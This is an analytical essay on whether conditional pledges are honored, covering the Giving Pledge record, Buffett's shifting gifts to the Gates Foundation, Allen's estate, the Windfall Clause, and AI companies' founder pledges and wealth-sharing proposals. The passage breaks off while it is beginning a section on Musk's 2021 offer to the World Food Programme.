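# Do Conditional Pledges Get Honored? The Record of Philanthropic and Corporate Promises, and What It Implies for Sharing AI Wealth

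## What a conditional pledge is and how to tell whether it was kept

A conditional pledge is a promise to give or share something if a stated event happens. A founder may promise half the proceeds to charity if she ever sells her company, or a company may promise to share its profits with the public if those profits exceed some enormous figure. Years or decades usually pass between the promise and the payment, and the people who stand to gain have usually paid nothing for the promise. The best-known collection of such promises is the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett founded in 2010. Its signers promise to give away most of their wealth during their lives or in their wills.

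AI has made it urgent to know whether such promises are kept. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, valued its co-founders' promise to give away 80 percent of their equity at $112 billion, and cited an estimate that the leading US AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. Charities cannot yet spend this money, and Anthropic's listing documents describe the founders' pledges as revocable and not legally binding (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*).

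### The parts of a pledge

To judge a pledge, one needs to know who made it, what event makes it due (the trigger), how much the promisor then owes and to whom, who can enforce it, and who can change it. For example, Buffett (2010), in *My Philanthropic Pledge*, promised philanthropy more than 99 percent of his wealth "during my lifetime or at death". The amount is a share of his wealth rather than a fixed sum, and his death is the last possible trigger. He also set a deadline of ten years after his estate is settled for spending the proceeds of his shares in Berkshire Hathaway, his investment company, and he ruled out endowments. He named no recipient and no one who could enforce the pledge against him or his heirs.

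The 2010 letter also left Buffett free to change the plan, and he has. *Warren Buffett omits annual donation to Bill Gates' foundation* (Funk, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he said his remaining shares would go to four foundations connected to his family by the end of 2034. Under the previous plan, his three children would have had ten years from his death to distribute them. The new deadline may well bring the money forward, but it applies to giving the shares to foundations, whereas the deadline in the 2010 letter applied to spending the proceeds.

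A pledge to give away half of one's wealth also needs a definition of which wealth counts. Albert Ueltschi, who founded the pilot-training company FlightSafety International, signed the Giving Pledge in 2012 and died a month later. According to Nonprofit Quarterly, he technically complied because tax planning had already moved much of his estimated $4 billion fortune out of his legal ownership. By one estimate, he gave 16 percent of the fortune.

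Much pledged money goes first to a vehicle that the donor or the donor's family controls or advises. A private foundation is a charity, usually funded by a single donor or family, that makes grants and must under US law pay out about 5 percent of its assets each year. A donor-advised fund is a charitable account that gives the donor an immediate tax deduction but has no deadline for paying working charities. (A public benefit corporation, which will come up often, is a for-profit company, not a charity, and its directors must by law balance stockholders' interests with a stated public benefit.) The Giving Pledge's *Frequently asked questions* counts gifts to signers' own foundations and to donor-advised funds as fulfilling the pledge. Such gifts can reasonably count as keeping a promise to give to philanthropy, but they are not enough to keep a promise to have the money spent.

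The main distinction in enforcement is between binding and revocable pledges. A pledge is binding if a court would enforce it or the donor has already irrevocably transferred the assets, and revocable if its maker can withdraw it without legal consequence. The Giving Pledge is revocable; an earlier edition of its *Frequently Asked Questions* called it a moral commitment, not a legally binding one.

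### Kinds of trigger

Some triggers leave the promisor much more control than others. An owner who has promised to give on selling a company can put off the sale. A stock market listing is harder to reverse, but it does not release the money at once. Insiders are normally subject to a lockup, a period in which they may not sell or give away their shares. Canelakes reported that the lockup for Anthropic's co-founders can last up to 365 days.

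A profit threshold depends on accounts that the promisor's own staff prepare. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) proposed that AI companies promise to give away part of any extremely large future profits, but worried that a company might avoid paying through "strategic accounting practices". A company's valuation can also serve as the trigger, though sometimes payment still requires a human decision. In Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), each 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline allows another 2 percent of its shares to go to a public benefit fund, at the board's discretion.

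A calendar date is the condition least open to dispute. Death is just as certain, but executors, trustees and heirs then have to carry out the pledge.

A pledge can also depend on what someone else does. From 2006, Buffett gave stock to the Gates Foundation every year on the unusual condition that the foundation give away the whole of the previous year's gift, on top of the 5 percent the law already required (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, *The Giving Pledge at 15*, 2025). The foundation controlled whether the condition was met and had a strong incentive to meet it.

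### Five outcomes, and one that is not a breach

A promisor keeps a conditional pledge by paying the promised amount to the promised kind of recipient once the triggering event happens, by the deadline or within a reasonable time if there was none. The standard example is Chuck Feeney, co-founder of Duty Free Shoppers, who gave away his $8 billion fortune through a foundation that paid out all it held and closed in 2020, three years before he died.

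A pledge paid in full after that time is late. A pledge is rewritten if the promisor changes the terms, before or after the trigger, to owe less or something different. For example, a founder who promised 10 percent of the sale price might say a month before the sale that she meant 10 percent of her after-tax gain. A pledge is redirected if the promised amount goes to a different recipient. Buffett left the Gates Foundation out of his 2026 gifts and announced about $6 billion for the four family foundations. Whether this counts as a redirection depends on which of his promises it is compared with. His 2010 letter named no recipient, so the change doesn't break that pledge, but it does redirect the yearly gifts to the Gates Foundation that he began in 2006.

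The remaining outcome is refusal. Few people announce that they will not pay, so a refused pledge can look like a late one for years. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, signed the Giving Pledge in 2010 and died in 2018 worth $20 billion, having given away about $2 billion. His estate gave almost $1 billion more to his foundation. In July 2025 Collins and colleagues found it unclear whether his sister Jody, the trustee of the estate, would ever give away enough of the rest to fulfill the pledge, citing her reluctance to part with other assets.

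A year later she agreed to sell his American football team, the Seattle Seahawks, for a reported $9.6 billion, having already sold his basketball team for an estimated $4.25 billion. *How Paul Allen's will is set to turn the $9.6B Seattle Seahawks sale into giving* (Randall, 2026) reports that Allen's estate plan directed the proceeds of his sports holdings to philanthropy, and that most of the Seahawks money should go to the family's foundation. The sale had closed by early September, when Henderson (2026) wrote *What the new Seahawks owners can learn from the Allens' legacy*.

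Half of what Allen gave and left comes to about $11 billion at 2018 values, so roughly another $8 billion would fulfil his pledge. He would have counted as falling short in 2025 but may count as having kept his pledge in 2027. People could still argue either way about whether he paid late, since a team is hard to sell and the pledge had no date. Working charities will wait even longer for the money. The foundation distributed $59 million in 2025, whereas 5 percent of $9.6 billion is $480 million a year.

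A pledge whose trigger never occurs should be counted as neither kept nor broken. A founder who promised half the sale price of a company owes nothing if the company fails, and a company that promised to share exceptional profits owes nothing if its profits stay ordinary.

### Why no single honoring rate exists

Suppose that 100 founders each pledge a share of the proceeds if they sell their companies. Ten of the companies fail, so those pledges can never come due. Fifty founders still own theirs, and the other 40 have sold. For 15 of those who sold, outsiders can't tell whether they gave privately or not at all. Among the remaining 25 founders, 16 honored the pledge, three paid late, two rewrote it, two redirected the money and two refused.

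| Pledges counted | Number | Honored | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pledges | 100 | 16 | 16% |
| Pledges that have fallen due | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| Pledges due, with a known outcome | 25 | 16 | 64% |

A critic can truthfully report that 16 percent of the pledges were kept, and a defender can truthfully report 64 percent. For someone who has to rely on such a promise, the right group is the forty pledges that fell due. The 40 percent rate for that group assumes that none of the fifteen silent founders paid. If all of them did, the rate is 31 in 40, or 78 percent. Counting late payments as kept raises the 64 percent to 76 percent.

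The share of pledges honored can differ from the share of promised money paid. Suppose one of the refused pledges was worth $1 billion and the other 24 of the 25 known pledges were worth $10 million each. The founders would then have honored 64 percent of the pledges but paid 13 percent of the money.

The share of Giving Pledge signers who kept their promise depends on which signers are counted. Twenty-two US signers had died by mid-2025. Eight had met the pledge, 13 had not, and one, according to Nonprofit Quarterly, had lost the fortune for reasons other than charity. The eight make up 36 percent of the signers who had died but 4 percent of all 194 US signers, and some of the estates were still open. The number of pledges is also slightly uncertain. The Chronicle of Philanthropy found that two couples had signed together and divorced, after which the former wives joined the list separately.

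Who keeps the record also matters. The Giving Pledge says it is "not an oversight organization". It publishes examples of generous signers, including Allen, but not a full list of results, which would also have to show the failures. The fullest outside count comes from Collins and colleagues at the Institute for Policy Studies, a research centre on inequality that wants higher taxes on great fortunes. They are open about the gaps in their data. Private foundations must disclose their major donors and grants, but donor-advised funds need not name donors, and the limited liability companies that some billionaires now use for their giving report only what they choose to. The count will therefore miss some undisclosed giving, and the Pledge's examples leave out unpublicized defaults. The truth probably lies between the two, though nobody can say where.

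Even a perfect count would not show the effect of pledging, because people who pledge may differ from people who do not. Buffett, again the clearest case, had committed his Berkshire stock to philanthropic foundations in 2006, four years before the Giving Pledge existed, and wrote his 2010 letter to "reiterate my intentions". His gifts are much better evidence about him than about how signing would affect someone who had no such plan.

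### A promise that grows dearer

The expected cost of a conditional pledge is much lower when someone makes it than after the condition is met. If a founder has a 1 in 100 chance of making $1 billion and promises half of it, her expected cost is $5 million (0.01 × 0.5 × $1 billion). If her company succeeds, the same promise costs her $500 million, a hundred times as much.

O'Keefe and colleagues considered a much larger case, an AI company that earns $5 trillion in 2060. Their proposed scale would oblige it to give away $488 billion a year. Assuming that the obligation then runs forever, and discounting future payments at 10 percent a year, they put its present cost at $64.9 billion if the windfall were certain. With a 1 in 100 chance of the windfall, the expected cost fell to $649 million, only about 60 percent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. A company might agree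 to a pledge with that expected cost, but in 2060 its directors would face a bill of $488 billion a year forever, a burden of nearly $4.9 trillion at the same discount rate.

Supporters like these pledges because they cost little to sign. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which models the idea formally, also notes that companies that join commit little of their expected revenue because a windfall is unlikely. But if signing costs almost nothing, people who have hardly thought about the pledge will sign along with people who fully intend to pay, so a signature does little to distinguish them. The temptation to rewrite the pledge or refuse to pay comes later, and it is greatest when the most money is at stake.

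How hard a pledge is to keep depends on more than its dollar amount. Buffett wrote that his family would "give up nothing we need or want" by keeping a 99 percent pledge, and a founder with $1 billion may find it easier to give away half than she would have when she had $100,000. A company is less likely to find it easy, because its stockholders want the money and its rivals may have promised nothing. A pledge that falls due at death feels easy to make even though the event is certain, because payment is far off and the heirs are the ones who will go without.

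## Four views of what such promises are worth

People who disagree about conditional pledges mostly disagree about what happens in the years between the promise and the payment. Some expect the promisor to back out as the cost rises. Others expect social pressure on the promisor to grow over the same years. A third group trusts only a contract that a court would enforce, and a fourth would rather not rely on the promisor at all. Many people combine these views. The Institute for Policy Studies, for example, expects billionaires to fall short and would tax them instead.

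### Promises fail when they become expensive

In the Institute for Policy Studies' *New Report “Giving Pledge at 15” by the Charity Reform Initiative* (2025), Chuck Collins and his colleagues call the Giving Pledge "unfulfilled, unfulfillable, and not our ticket to a fairer, better future". They call it unfulfillable partly because great fortunes grow faster than their owners give them away. Suppose a $10 billion fortune grows by 8 percent a year, and its owner gives away 4 percent of it at the end of each year. After 15 years she has given away $8.4 billion and still has $17.2 billion, so she has given only a third of the total, well short of half. According to Lichtenberg's *'The man who dies rich dies disgraced'* (2026), even Buffett's stake in Berkshire grew faster than he gave it away, although he has given more than $60 billion since 2006.

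Signers could still make up the difference in their wills. But the Institute also objects that most of the money given so far has gone to private foundations. The donors get their tax deductions at once, and their families may control the money for generations. Collins warns of taxpayer-subsidized "billionaire charity dynasties." On this view, a signer can fulfill the pledge as written and still keep much of the power that came with the fortune.

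The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) makes a related argument about companies in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training or delay releasing its models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped that promise in 2026, arguing that pausing alone would help nobody while competitors continued. The promise concerned safety rather than money, but like a conditional pledge, it became hard to keep only once its condition was met.

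Mowshowitz argues that the company benefited from the promise long before keeping it required any sacrifice. Employees cited the policy to answer critics, and people made career decisions partly because of it. Then the company changed the terms, as the policy had always technically allowed. He concludes that there are now "no commitments, only statements of intent". He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of the AI companies, who says that whenever they promise to do something safe and expensive later, "they renege as soon as the bill comes due".

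Anthropic's defenders don't accept that this was bad faith. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, thinks the company made its specific commitments with too little information to choose them well. Mowshowitz partly agrees. He thinks dropping the promise may have been right, and that doing so openly was better than quietly breaking it later. But he thinks a company should face consequences for breaking its word even when it has good reasons, because otherwise its next promise is worth very little.

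He is just as pessimistic about promises of money. When OpenAI removed the cap on its investors' profits, its nonprofit received a 26 percent stake and a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Mowshowitz writes that he does not expect OpenAI to honor that right. He thinks a charity's claim on a company's profits is "unnatural", meaning that people with money at stake will keep trying to take it away. The charity has to win every fight, and he expects it to lose eventually.

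### Promises work slowly, through norms

The Giving Pledge's leaders describe its purpose differently. *Peter Thiel is actively convincing billionaires to abandon The Giving Pledge* (Angelo, 2026) quotes its interim leader, Taryn Jensen, who says that in its early years the Pledge "helped build norms where few existed". She says it now aims to create a culture in which giving is normal and to offer practical support to people who have already committed. More than half of its members took part in its events or learning sessions in 2025. She adds that many signers have already met their commitments and others are working toward them. *Warren Buffett Defends the Giving Pledge as ‘Billionaire Backlash’ Grows* (Shibu, 2026) quotes an email to The New York Times in which Buffett called the Pledge "quite a success" and said he still contacts possible members on a small scale.

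If the Pledge works this way, a count after 15 years comes too early. A 50-year-old signer who has given little can still keep her promise in her will. In the meantime, she has made a public statement that her friends, her children and the press can hold her to. The relevant measure is how much she gives in total, including through her will, compared with what she would have given without the pledge.

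Some of the pressure comes from inside the family. In *Philanthropy leader at Warren Buffett and Bill Gates' Giving Pledge*, Fore (2026) interviewed Katherine Lorenz, who leads the Pledge's network of heirs and younger relatives. She says more of them are telling their parents that "it's time to give it away and to give it away faster", and that the older generation is sometimes the barrier. If she is right, heirs may be the best enforcers of a pledge that falls due at death, even though they stand to lose most from it. However, heirs who join a philanthropic network are probably keener on giving than most.

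The idea that the rich should feel ashamed to keep their money is much older than the Pledge. Gates and Buffett credit Andrew Carnegie's 1889 essay on wealth as their inspiration. Carnegie wrote that "the man who dies thus rich dies disgraced", and gave away about 90 percent of his fortune. But as Lichtenberg points out, he would not have approved of how long the Pledge lets donors wait. He wanted the rich to give away nearly everything while they were alive, so that they could see the results and correct their mistakes. One can therefore believe in the power of reputation and still think that the Pledge should require donors to give more, and sooner.

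This argument has a corporate version too. Anthropic says its safety policy led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own, and legislators in California and New York later wrote the idea into law. thezvi accepts that soft commitments did this much good and regrets losing them, but he thinks they worked because breaking them was embarrassing. Such a norm depends on people getting angry when someone breaks it, and on the promisor caring about their anger.

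### Legal form decides

Cullen O'Keefe, the lead author of *The Windfall Clause*, would rather have a contract. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause* (2020), he argues first that signing has a low expected cost while nobody knows which AI company will win. Signing also brings some benefits right away, such as goodwill from customers and staff and a lower risk that governments will tax or seize the company's profits.

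Companies have to make this promise early. O'Keefe says that signing becomes more expensive each year as the winners become easier to guess. A company close to building AGI, meaning AI that could do nearly all the work people do, probably couldn't sign at all, because its directors would be giving away money they fully expected to earn and would struggle to justify this to stockholders.

But an early promise is also easy to make. O'Keefe jokes that he would happily commit now to giving away 75 percent of a trillion dollars if he ever had it. He therefore wants a contract, which would legally require the company to pay even when it would rather not. A binding promise would also let outsiders distinguish companies that have committed themselves from those that only say they want to share.

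O'Keefe acknowledges that a company could evade a contract by moving its profits to a sister company or selling the valuable technology to a firm that never signed. He thinks careful drafting could prevent most of this, and that a trigger based on the company's market value might be harder to manipulate than one based on profits. He takes more seriously the possibility that a company with AGI would be too powerful for any court to control. He notes that people do sometimes win lawsuits against the US government, but he regards the problem as unsolved.

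O'Keefe worked at OpenAI when he gave the interview, and he described its profit cap as similar in many ways to his proposal. OpenAI has since removed the cap. Mowshowitz sees this as a promise dropped under pressure, as he would have predicted. Someone who shares O'Keefe's view could answer that the terms were still too easy to change, and that the next promise needs stronger terms.

### Sharing should not depend on promises

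*Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that the AI companies themselves say sharing the wealth is imperative, given what the technology could do to people's jobs. One might ask why, in that case, sharing it should be voluntary.

Senator Bernie Sanders would require AI companies to share their wealth. The bill he introduced in June 2026 would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies and put the proceeds in a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund that a state holds for its citizens (Cappelletti, 2026, *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI*). Sanders estimates the fund would be worth nearly $7 trillion. An initial dividend of 5 percent a year would come to about $350 billion, or roughly $1,000 for each person in the US. An independent commission would manage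 the fund and could block company decisions that hurt the public (McNeal, 2026, *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*).

The bill's supporters argue that the public already has a claim to part of AI companies' profits, because the companies trained their models on material that the public produced. Sanders made that claim in the phrase that Hale (2026) took as a title, *'The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us'*. In *Tell Congress*, a petition for the bill, the campaign group MoveOn also cites the labor and infrastructure behind the industry, and argues that the gains will stay with the richest 1 percent unless Congress acts. Even a pledge kept in full leaves the promisor to decide how much to share and with whom.

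The Institute for Policy Studies reaches a similar conclusion about billionaires in general. It proposes several reforms to philanthropy, including faster payouts from foundations, but considers fair taxes on wealth the most important remedy. It also notes that philanthropy costs the public money, because donors' tax deductions reduce what the Treasury collects.

O'Keefe had considered both a tax and a public fund in 2020 but preferred a contract. A tax normally benefits the country that levies it, whereas a company could agree to share its profits with people everywhere. He also thought it would be easier to persuade a handful of companies than to pass a robust tax law. Buying enough stock for a public fund would be very expensive, he noted, and the US Constitution requires the government to compensate owners if it takes their shares. Sanders's plan avoids the purchase price by collecting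 a tax in stock, though the companies would very likely challenge such a tax in court. O'Keefe also suggested that a good enough tax might one day replace a company's obligations under the contract.

These views are harder to reconcile on politics. O'Keefe offers companies a lower risk of taxation as a reason to sign. Someone who wants the tax would be suspicious of that, because a promise the company may never keep could help it avoid a legally binding tax.

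### The case for breaking a pledge

Some people think that the rich should not keep these promises. Peter Thiel, the investor and co-founder of PayPal, says he has urged about a dozen signers of the Giving Pledge to withdraw, and that most of those he has talked to at least regret signing. He warned Elon Musk that Musk's money would go to "left-wing nonprofits" chosen by Bill Gates. According to Thiel, Musk asked whether he was supposed to give it to his children instead (Coacci 2025, *Peter Thiel says he warned Elon Musk to ditch donating*). Gates has no such power under the Pledge, which lets signers choose their own causes. But Thiel and his allies also argue more broadly that building successful businesses is the "real way to give back", as Shibu reports. On this view, a founder who reinvests her pledged billions does more good than one who donates them, though her promise may still have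 been worth something to the people who relied on it. Thiel's campaign also matters to anyone who counts on norms, since peer pressure can lead billionaires to withdraw as well as to sign.

### Where the views part

Six disputed questions separate these positions, and the record can help with all of them.

1. Do rich people follow through? The Institute says mostly not, while the Pledge's leaders say that many already have. Part of the dispute is over when to count and which gifts to include.

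2. Does it help to promise before the money exists? O'Keefe's argument depends on it, but people who sign early may feel free to reconsider once they are rich.

3. Do companies keep promises tied to a date or an event? Mowshowitz and Yudkowsky expect them to back out whenever keeping the promise is costly. Their examples come largely from AI safety, where a company that keeps its word may fall behind its rivals. A promise to give away money could fare better, especially if the company can pay in shares and keep its cash for research.

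4. Can anyone enforce the promise? A contract helps only if somebody has both the right to sue and a reason to do it. The eventual beneficiaries of a promise to humanity may have neither.

5. Do directors' duties forbid payment? Directors owe the company and its stockholders loyalty and care, which may seem to rule out giving away a fortune. O'Keefe thinks that US courts would judge the decision by what it was expected to cost when the directors made it, and would let it stand. The investment firm Variant takes a stricter line in *AI Governance*: the law does not let directors of an ordinary corporation put a mission ahead of stockholders' returns. Becoming a public benefit corporation relaxes that rule, but by Variant's account it doesn't bind the company to its mission, because stockholders can drop the status by a simple majority.

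6. Who can rewrite the terms? Anthropic's founders can revoke their pledges. The company's public benefit fund already holds shares, but Anthropic owns the fund outright and says it chose that form over a charity so that it could adjust how it gives. Even a contract can change if the parties to it agree, and a later Congress could repeal Sanders's tax or spend the fund on something else.

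## Whether billionaires give what they pledged

The Giving Pledge offers the best evidence on whether rich people give what they promise. It is a moral rather than a legal commitment to give away more than half of one's wealth, and donations to political parties and candidates do not count toward it.

### What the 2025 study counted

Collins and colleagues at the Institute for Policy Studies estimated how much each signer they assessed had given to charity, then divided that amount by the sum of the signer's giving and remaining wealth. A signer who has given $3 billion and still has $7 billion scores 30 percent, and a score of 50 percent or more counts as keeping the pledge. They used Forbes's April 2025 estimates of wealth. They estimated giving from foundations' tax returns, press reports and donors' announcements, and tried to count money given rather than money promised.

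The study lists 256 signers, counting each couple or family as one. Its best-known figures cover much smaller groups.

| Finding | Whom it covers |
|---|---|
| 8 kept the pledge | The 22 US signers who had died, whatever year they signed |
| One couple has given half | The 32 US signers from 2010 who were alive and still billionaires |
| Wealth up 283 percent since 2010 | The same 32 |
| 17.8 percent of wealth given on average | The same 32 |
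| $206 billion given, 80 percent of it to private foundations | All 57 US signers from 2010 |
| Combined wealth of $1.7 trillion | The 110 US signers, from any year, who were still billionaires |

The press sometimes mixed these groups together. Lutz (2025), in *Bill and Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett’s Giving Pledge*, reported that only 9 of the 256 had followed through, counting the eight dead signers and the one living couple. But the study tested only 54 signers against the 50 percent mark, so the rate is 9 in 54, or 17 percent. The other 202 include MacKenzie Scott, who signed in 2019. She had given away almost $19 billion by the end of 2024 and had about $24 billion left, so she would score 44 percent.

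### The signers who have died

A will is a signer's last chance to keep the pledge, so there is little room to argue about timing once a signer has died. On average, the 22 signers who had died gave away 43 percent of their wealth. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential?* (2025), the eight who gave away more than half include Chuck Feeney, the hotel heir Barron Hilton and the oilman T. Boone Pickens.

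Pickens gave about $1 billion and died with $500 million, so by this measure he gave away 67 percent of his wealth. But he had been worth $4 billion in 2007, before his investments lost about half their value in the recession. His gifts equal only 25 percent of that peak fortune, so the measure makes donors look more generous when they lose money.

David Rockefeller, the banker, is harder to classify. When he died in 2017, he was worth $3.3 billion. Most of it was in trusts for his children, and he left about $700 million to charity. Collins and colleagues estimate that he gave a total of $1.7 billion, about a third of his wealth, and conclude that he fell short of his pledge. But the Giving Pledge lists him among signers who "have met or are well on their way to meeting" theirs. Apart from the trusts, nearly everything he had went to charity.

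Albert Ueltschi signed the pledge a month before he died. His will left charities nothing if there was no estate tax at his death, so he seems to have cared more about the tax than about the pledge. The tax had lapsed in 2010 but was back by 2012, and the charities got their money.

The study also miscalculates the share given by signers who have died. It adds their charitable bequests to their wealth at death, which already includes those bequests. Suppose a signer gave nothing during her life, died with $10 billion and left half to charity. She kept her pledge, but the formula divides $5 billion by $15 billion and gets 33 percent. Correcting the error raises Rockefeller from 34 to about 40 percent, still short of half. The error could matter more for someone who gave mainly through a will.

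The authors also don't seem to have used the formula every time, since it would give Hilton 44 percent and they report 77. They value the 14 dead signers from 2010 at $59 billion but all 22 dead signers at $43.4 billion, which can't both be right. Eight in 22 is a reasonable estimate, but one or two signers may be misclassified.

### The living signers

Laura and John Arnold are the only living couple the study found to have given away more than half of their wealth. They had given $4.76 billion, mostly to their own foundation, and had $2.93 billion left, so they had given 62 percent of the combined amount. If the other 31 signers in their group had given enough in 2025 to reach half, charities would have received another $367 billion.

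However, the study scored only people who were still billionaires, so it left out some of those most likely to have kept the pledge. Eleven living signers from 2010 had fallen below a billion dollars, seven of them largely because they had given so much away. They include David and Barbara Green, who founded the craft chain Hobby Lobby and gave away their ownership of it. Some of the seven had barely been billionaires, so they may have fallen below a billion dollars without giving away half their wealth. If all seven did give half, at least 8 of the 43 living signers, or 19 percent, would have kept the pledge, instead of 1 of 32.

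The Pledge's defenders answer more simply that a pledge payable by will is not yet due. They are right, so nobody should call the other 31 defaulters. But their promises now depend on wills that outsiders can't read and the signers can change. Signers can also withdraw from the Pledge, as Peter Thiel has been urging them to do. Any future count should include people who withdrew, because otherwise the record would improve every time a reluctant signer left.

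Collins himself doesn't put all the blame on the donors. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that their wealth is growing faster than they are giving it away because of "the way the economy is organized right now". The 283 percent growth in their wealth supports him, with some qualifications. The study describes it as almost 19 percent a year, but that is the total divided by 15 years, and the compound rate is 9.4 percent. About a quarter of the gain belongs to one couple, Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, whose fortune rose from $4 billion to $173 billion. The figure also leaves out everyone who had stopped being a billionaire, whether by giving or losing money.

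Even so, the test is hard to pass when a fortune grows at about that rate. Suppose a $1 billion fortune grows by 10 percent a year, and its owner gives away 5 percent of it after each year's growth. The fortune is multiplied by 1.10 × 0.95, or 1.045, each year, so after 15 years she has $1.94 billion. She has also given away about $1.14 billion, more than she started with. But she fails the test because that is only 37 percent of the $3.08 billion she has either given away or still has.

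"Unfulfillable" is too strong, because she could still keep her pledge. If she had given a little over 7 percent a year, her giving would have passed half by the fifteenth year. At 5 percent, it would pass half in the thirty-ninth. She could also stop giving after 15 years and keep the pledge by leaving charity about a fifth of what remained, assuming her fortune stopped growing then.

Her giving also looks much larger if one counts shares instead of dollars. Suppose her whole fortune is stock in one company. If she gives away 5 percent of her remaining shares 15 times, she keeps 46 percent of the original shares and charities receive 54 percent. Under the study's formula, she has given only 37 percent, because it values each gift at the price on the day she made it but values the shares she kept at today's price. A donor who gives early therefore gets less credit than one who gives the same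 shares after the price rises.

Between 2001 and 2016, the venture capitalist John Doerr and his wife Anne gave their foundation stock worth $34 million at the time. The shares rose so much that the foundation has made an estimated $583 million in grants and still has $227 million.

Warren Buffett may pass or fail depending on the measure used. In a 2025 statement published by his company, Berkshire Hathaway, he said he owned 474,998 Class A shares when he began his large gifts in 2006. After his July 2026 gifts he had 188,290, so he has parted with 60 percent. Forbes credits him with giving away 30 percent of his wealth, a figure that Lake (2026) cites in *George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge*. Counting shares seems fairer to him, since a charity that wanted the later gains could have held on to the stock. But outsiders can rarely make that calculation for donors who have bought and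 sold many different assets.

### Where the money went

Of the $206 billion that the 2010 signers had given, an estimated $164 billion went to private foundations. Another $5 billion, and probably more that the study couldn't trace, went to donor-advised funds.

The Giving Pledge complained to Fortune that the study gave a "misleading picture" because it excluded gifts to foundations and other intermediaries. But the study's count of kept pledges included those gifts, and both the Arnolds and Hilton passed mainly because of them. The Pledge's other complaint, that the data are incomplete, is much stronger. Ken Langone, an investor who signed in 2010, and his wife Elaine prefer to give anonymously and have no private foundation, so the $371 million in public gifts that the study found may be well short of their real total.

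Collins and colleagues say the $164 billion went to the donors' "own" foundations, which can't be quite right. Buffett said he had given about $55 billion by 2024, mostly to the Gates Foundation, which was not his family's, though he was a trustee until 2021. Only $37 billion of the total went anywhere other than foundations and donor-advised funds, so at least $13 billion of his gifts must be in the foundation figure or missing from the total.

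Foundations also differ greatly in how fast they pass the money on. The 44 foundations of living 2010 signers paid out a median of 9.2 percent of their assets in 2023, nearly twice the legal minimum. By contrast, the foundation of America Online founder Steve Case and his wife Jean granted about $0.9 million over five years. It paid about $1.6 million to its trustees and five best-paid staff, and counted those payments toward its required distributions. Hedge fund manager Paul Singer's foundation sent 73 percent of its grants over ten years to donor-advised funds, where outsiders can no longer trace the money.

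### Buffett's promise to the Gates Foundation

Buffett's 2006 promise, unlike his Giving Pledge, had named recipients and a schedule. In June 2006 he committed 10 million Class B shares of Berkshire to the Gates Foundation and smaller blocks to four foundations connected to his family. He would deliver 5 percent of the remaining shares each year. *After donating $48 billion to the Gates Foundation* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the promise as a lifetime pledge that Buffett's letter called "irrevocable".

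Warren Buffett's pledge to the Gates Foundation came with three conditions. Bill or Melinda Gates had to be alive and active in the foundation, the foundation had to remain a charity, and it had to spend his gifts in full each year. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Warren Buffett Has Given $50.7 Billion Toward Historic Multibillion-Dollar Pledges* (2023), the foundation could also meet the third condition by carrying extra spending forward or making up a shortfall the following year.

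Buffett paid every year from 2006 to 2025. The foundation received about $48 billion, more than all five pledges combined were worth when he made them. In a statement Berkshire Hathaway released in November 2023, he wrote that the 2006 pledges "continue until my death".

Buffett stopped giving to the Gates Foundation in 2026. In June The Wall Street Journal reported that he was holding back his summer gift until a law firm had reviewed the foundation's dealings with the convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. On July 14, without waiting for the review, he gave all of that summer's gifts, just under $6 billion, to the family foundations. The next day he said the decision had more to do with his children being ready to give away his fortune than with Gates's ties to Epstein (Funk 2026, *Warren Buffett on Bill Gates’ ‘distasteful’ friendship with Jeffrey Epstein*). The review, which appeared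 about a week later, found roughly 30 meetings with Epstein but no evidence that the foundation had paid him (Lake 2026, *Warren Buffett called Bill Gates’ Epstein ties ‘distasteful’*).

By the terms of Buffett's pledge, another gift was due. Buffett was still alive, and neither of the reasons reported for the change was among his three conditions. French Gates had left the foundation in 2024, but the pledge required only one of the Gateses to stay, and Bill Gates was still on the board. On Buffett's schedule, the gift would have been about 9 million shares, worth about $4.5 billion. That is almost half of what the foundation plans to spend in a year, although Gates has promised it nearly all of his own fortune.

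How much more Buffett owed depends on whether his pledge extended past his death, and accounts differ. *Buffett to Give Away Fortune* (Elfenbein, 2006) quotes a 2006 Fortune article saying the gifts would come from Buffett "or through his estate". If that was the pledge, he changed it in 2024, when he decided to leave the foundation nothing in his will. After 20 payments, each 5 percent of the remaining shares, 36 percent of the promised shares were left. That is about 179 million at today's share count, worth almost $90 billion in July 2026. But Fortune (2024) cited reporting that Buffett had told the foundation his pledges covered only his lifetime. In that case Buffett, who was 95, owed it one payment a year for the rest of his life.

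Buffett has kept his promise to give much better than his promise to the Gates Foundation. His 2026 gifts were about as large as the previous summer's. To give away his remaining $140 billion of stock by his new deadline of 2034, he will have to give more than $17 billion a year, nearly three times his present rate. But faster giving doesn't help a charity that had planned around a particular donor. Whether the Gates Foundation could have enforced the pledge in court is a separate question, but in public it thanked Buffett for his gifts.

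### Musk, Bezos and Soros

Elon Musk signed the Giving Pledge in 2012, but his best-known conditional promise was a tweet. In October 2021 the head of the World Food Programme, the United Nations' food aid agency, said $6 billion from billionaires could help 42 million people at risk of famine. Musk replied that he would sell Tesla stock and pay if the agency could explain exactly how $6 billion would solve world hunger. He also wanted its accounts to be public. About two weeks later the agency published a $6.6 billion plan to feed the 42 million people for a year.

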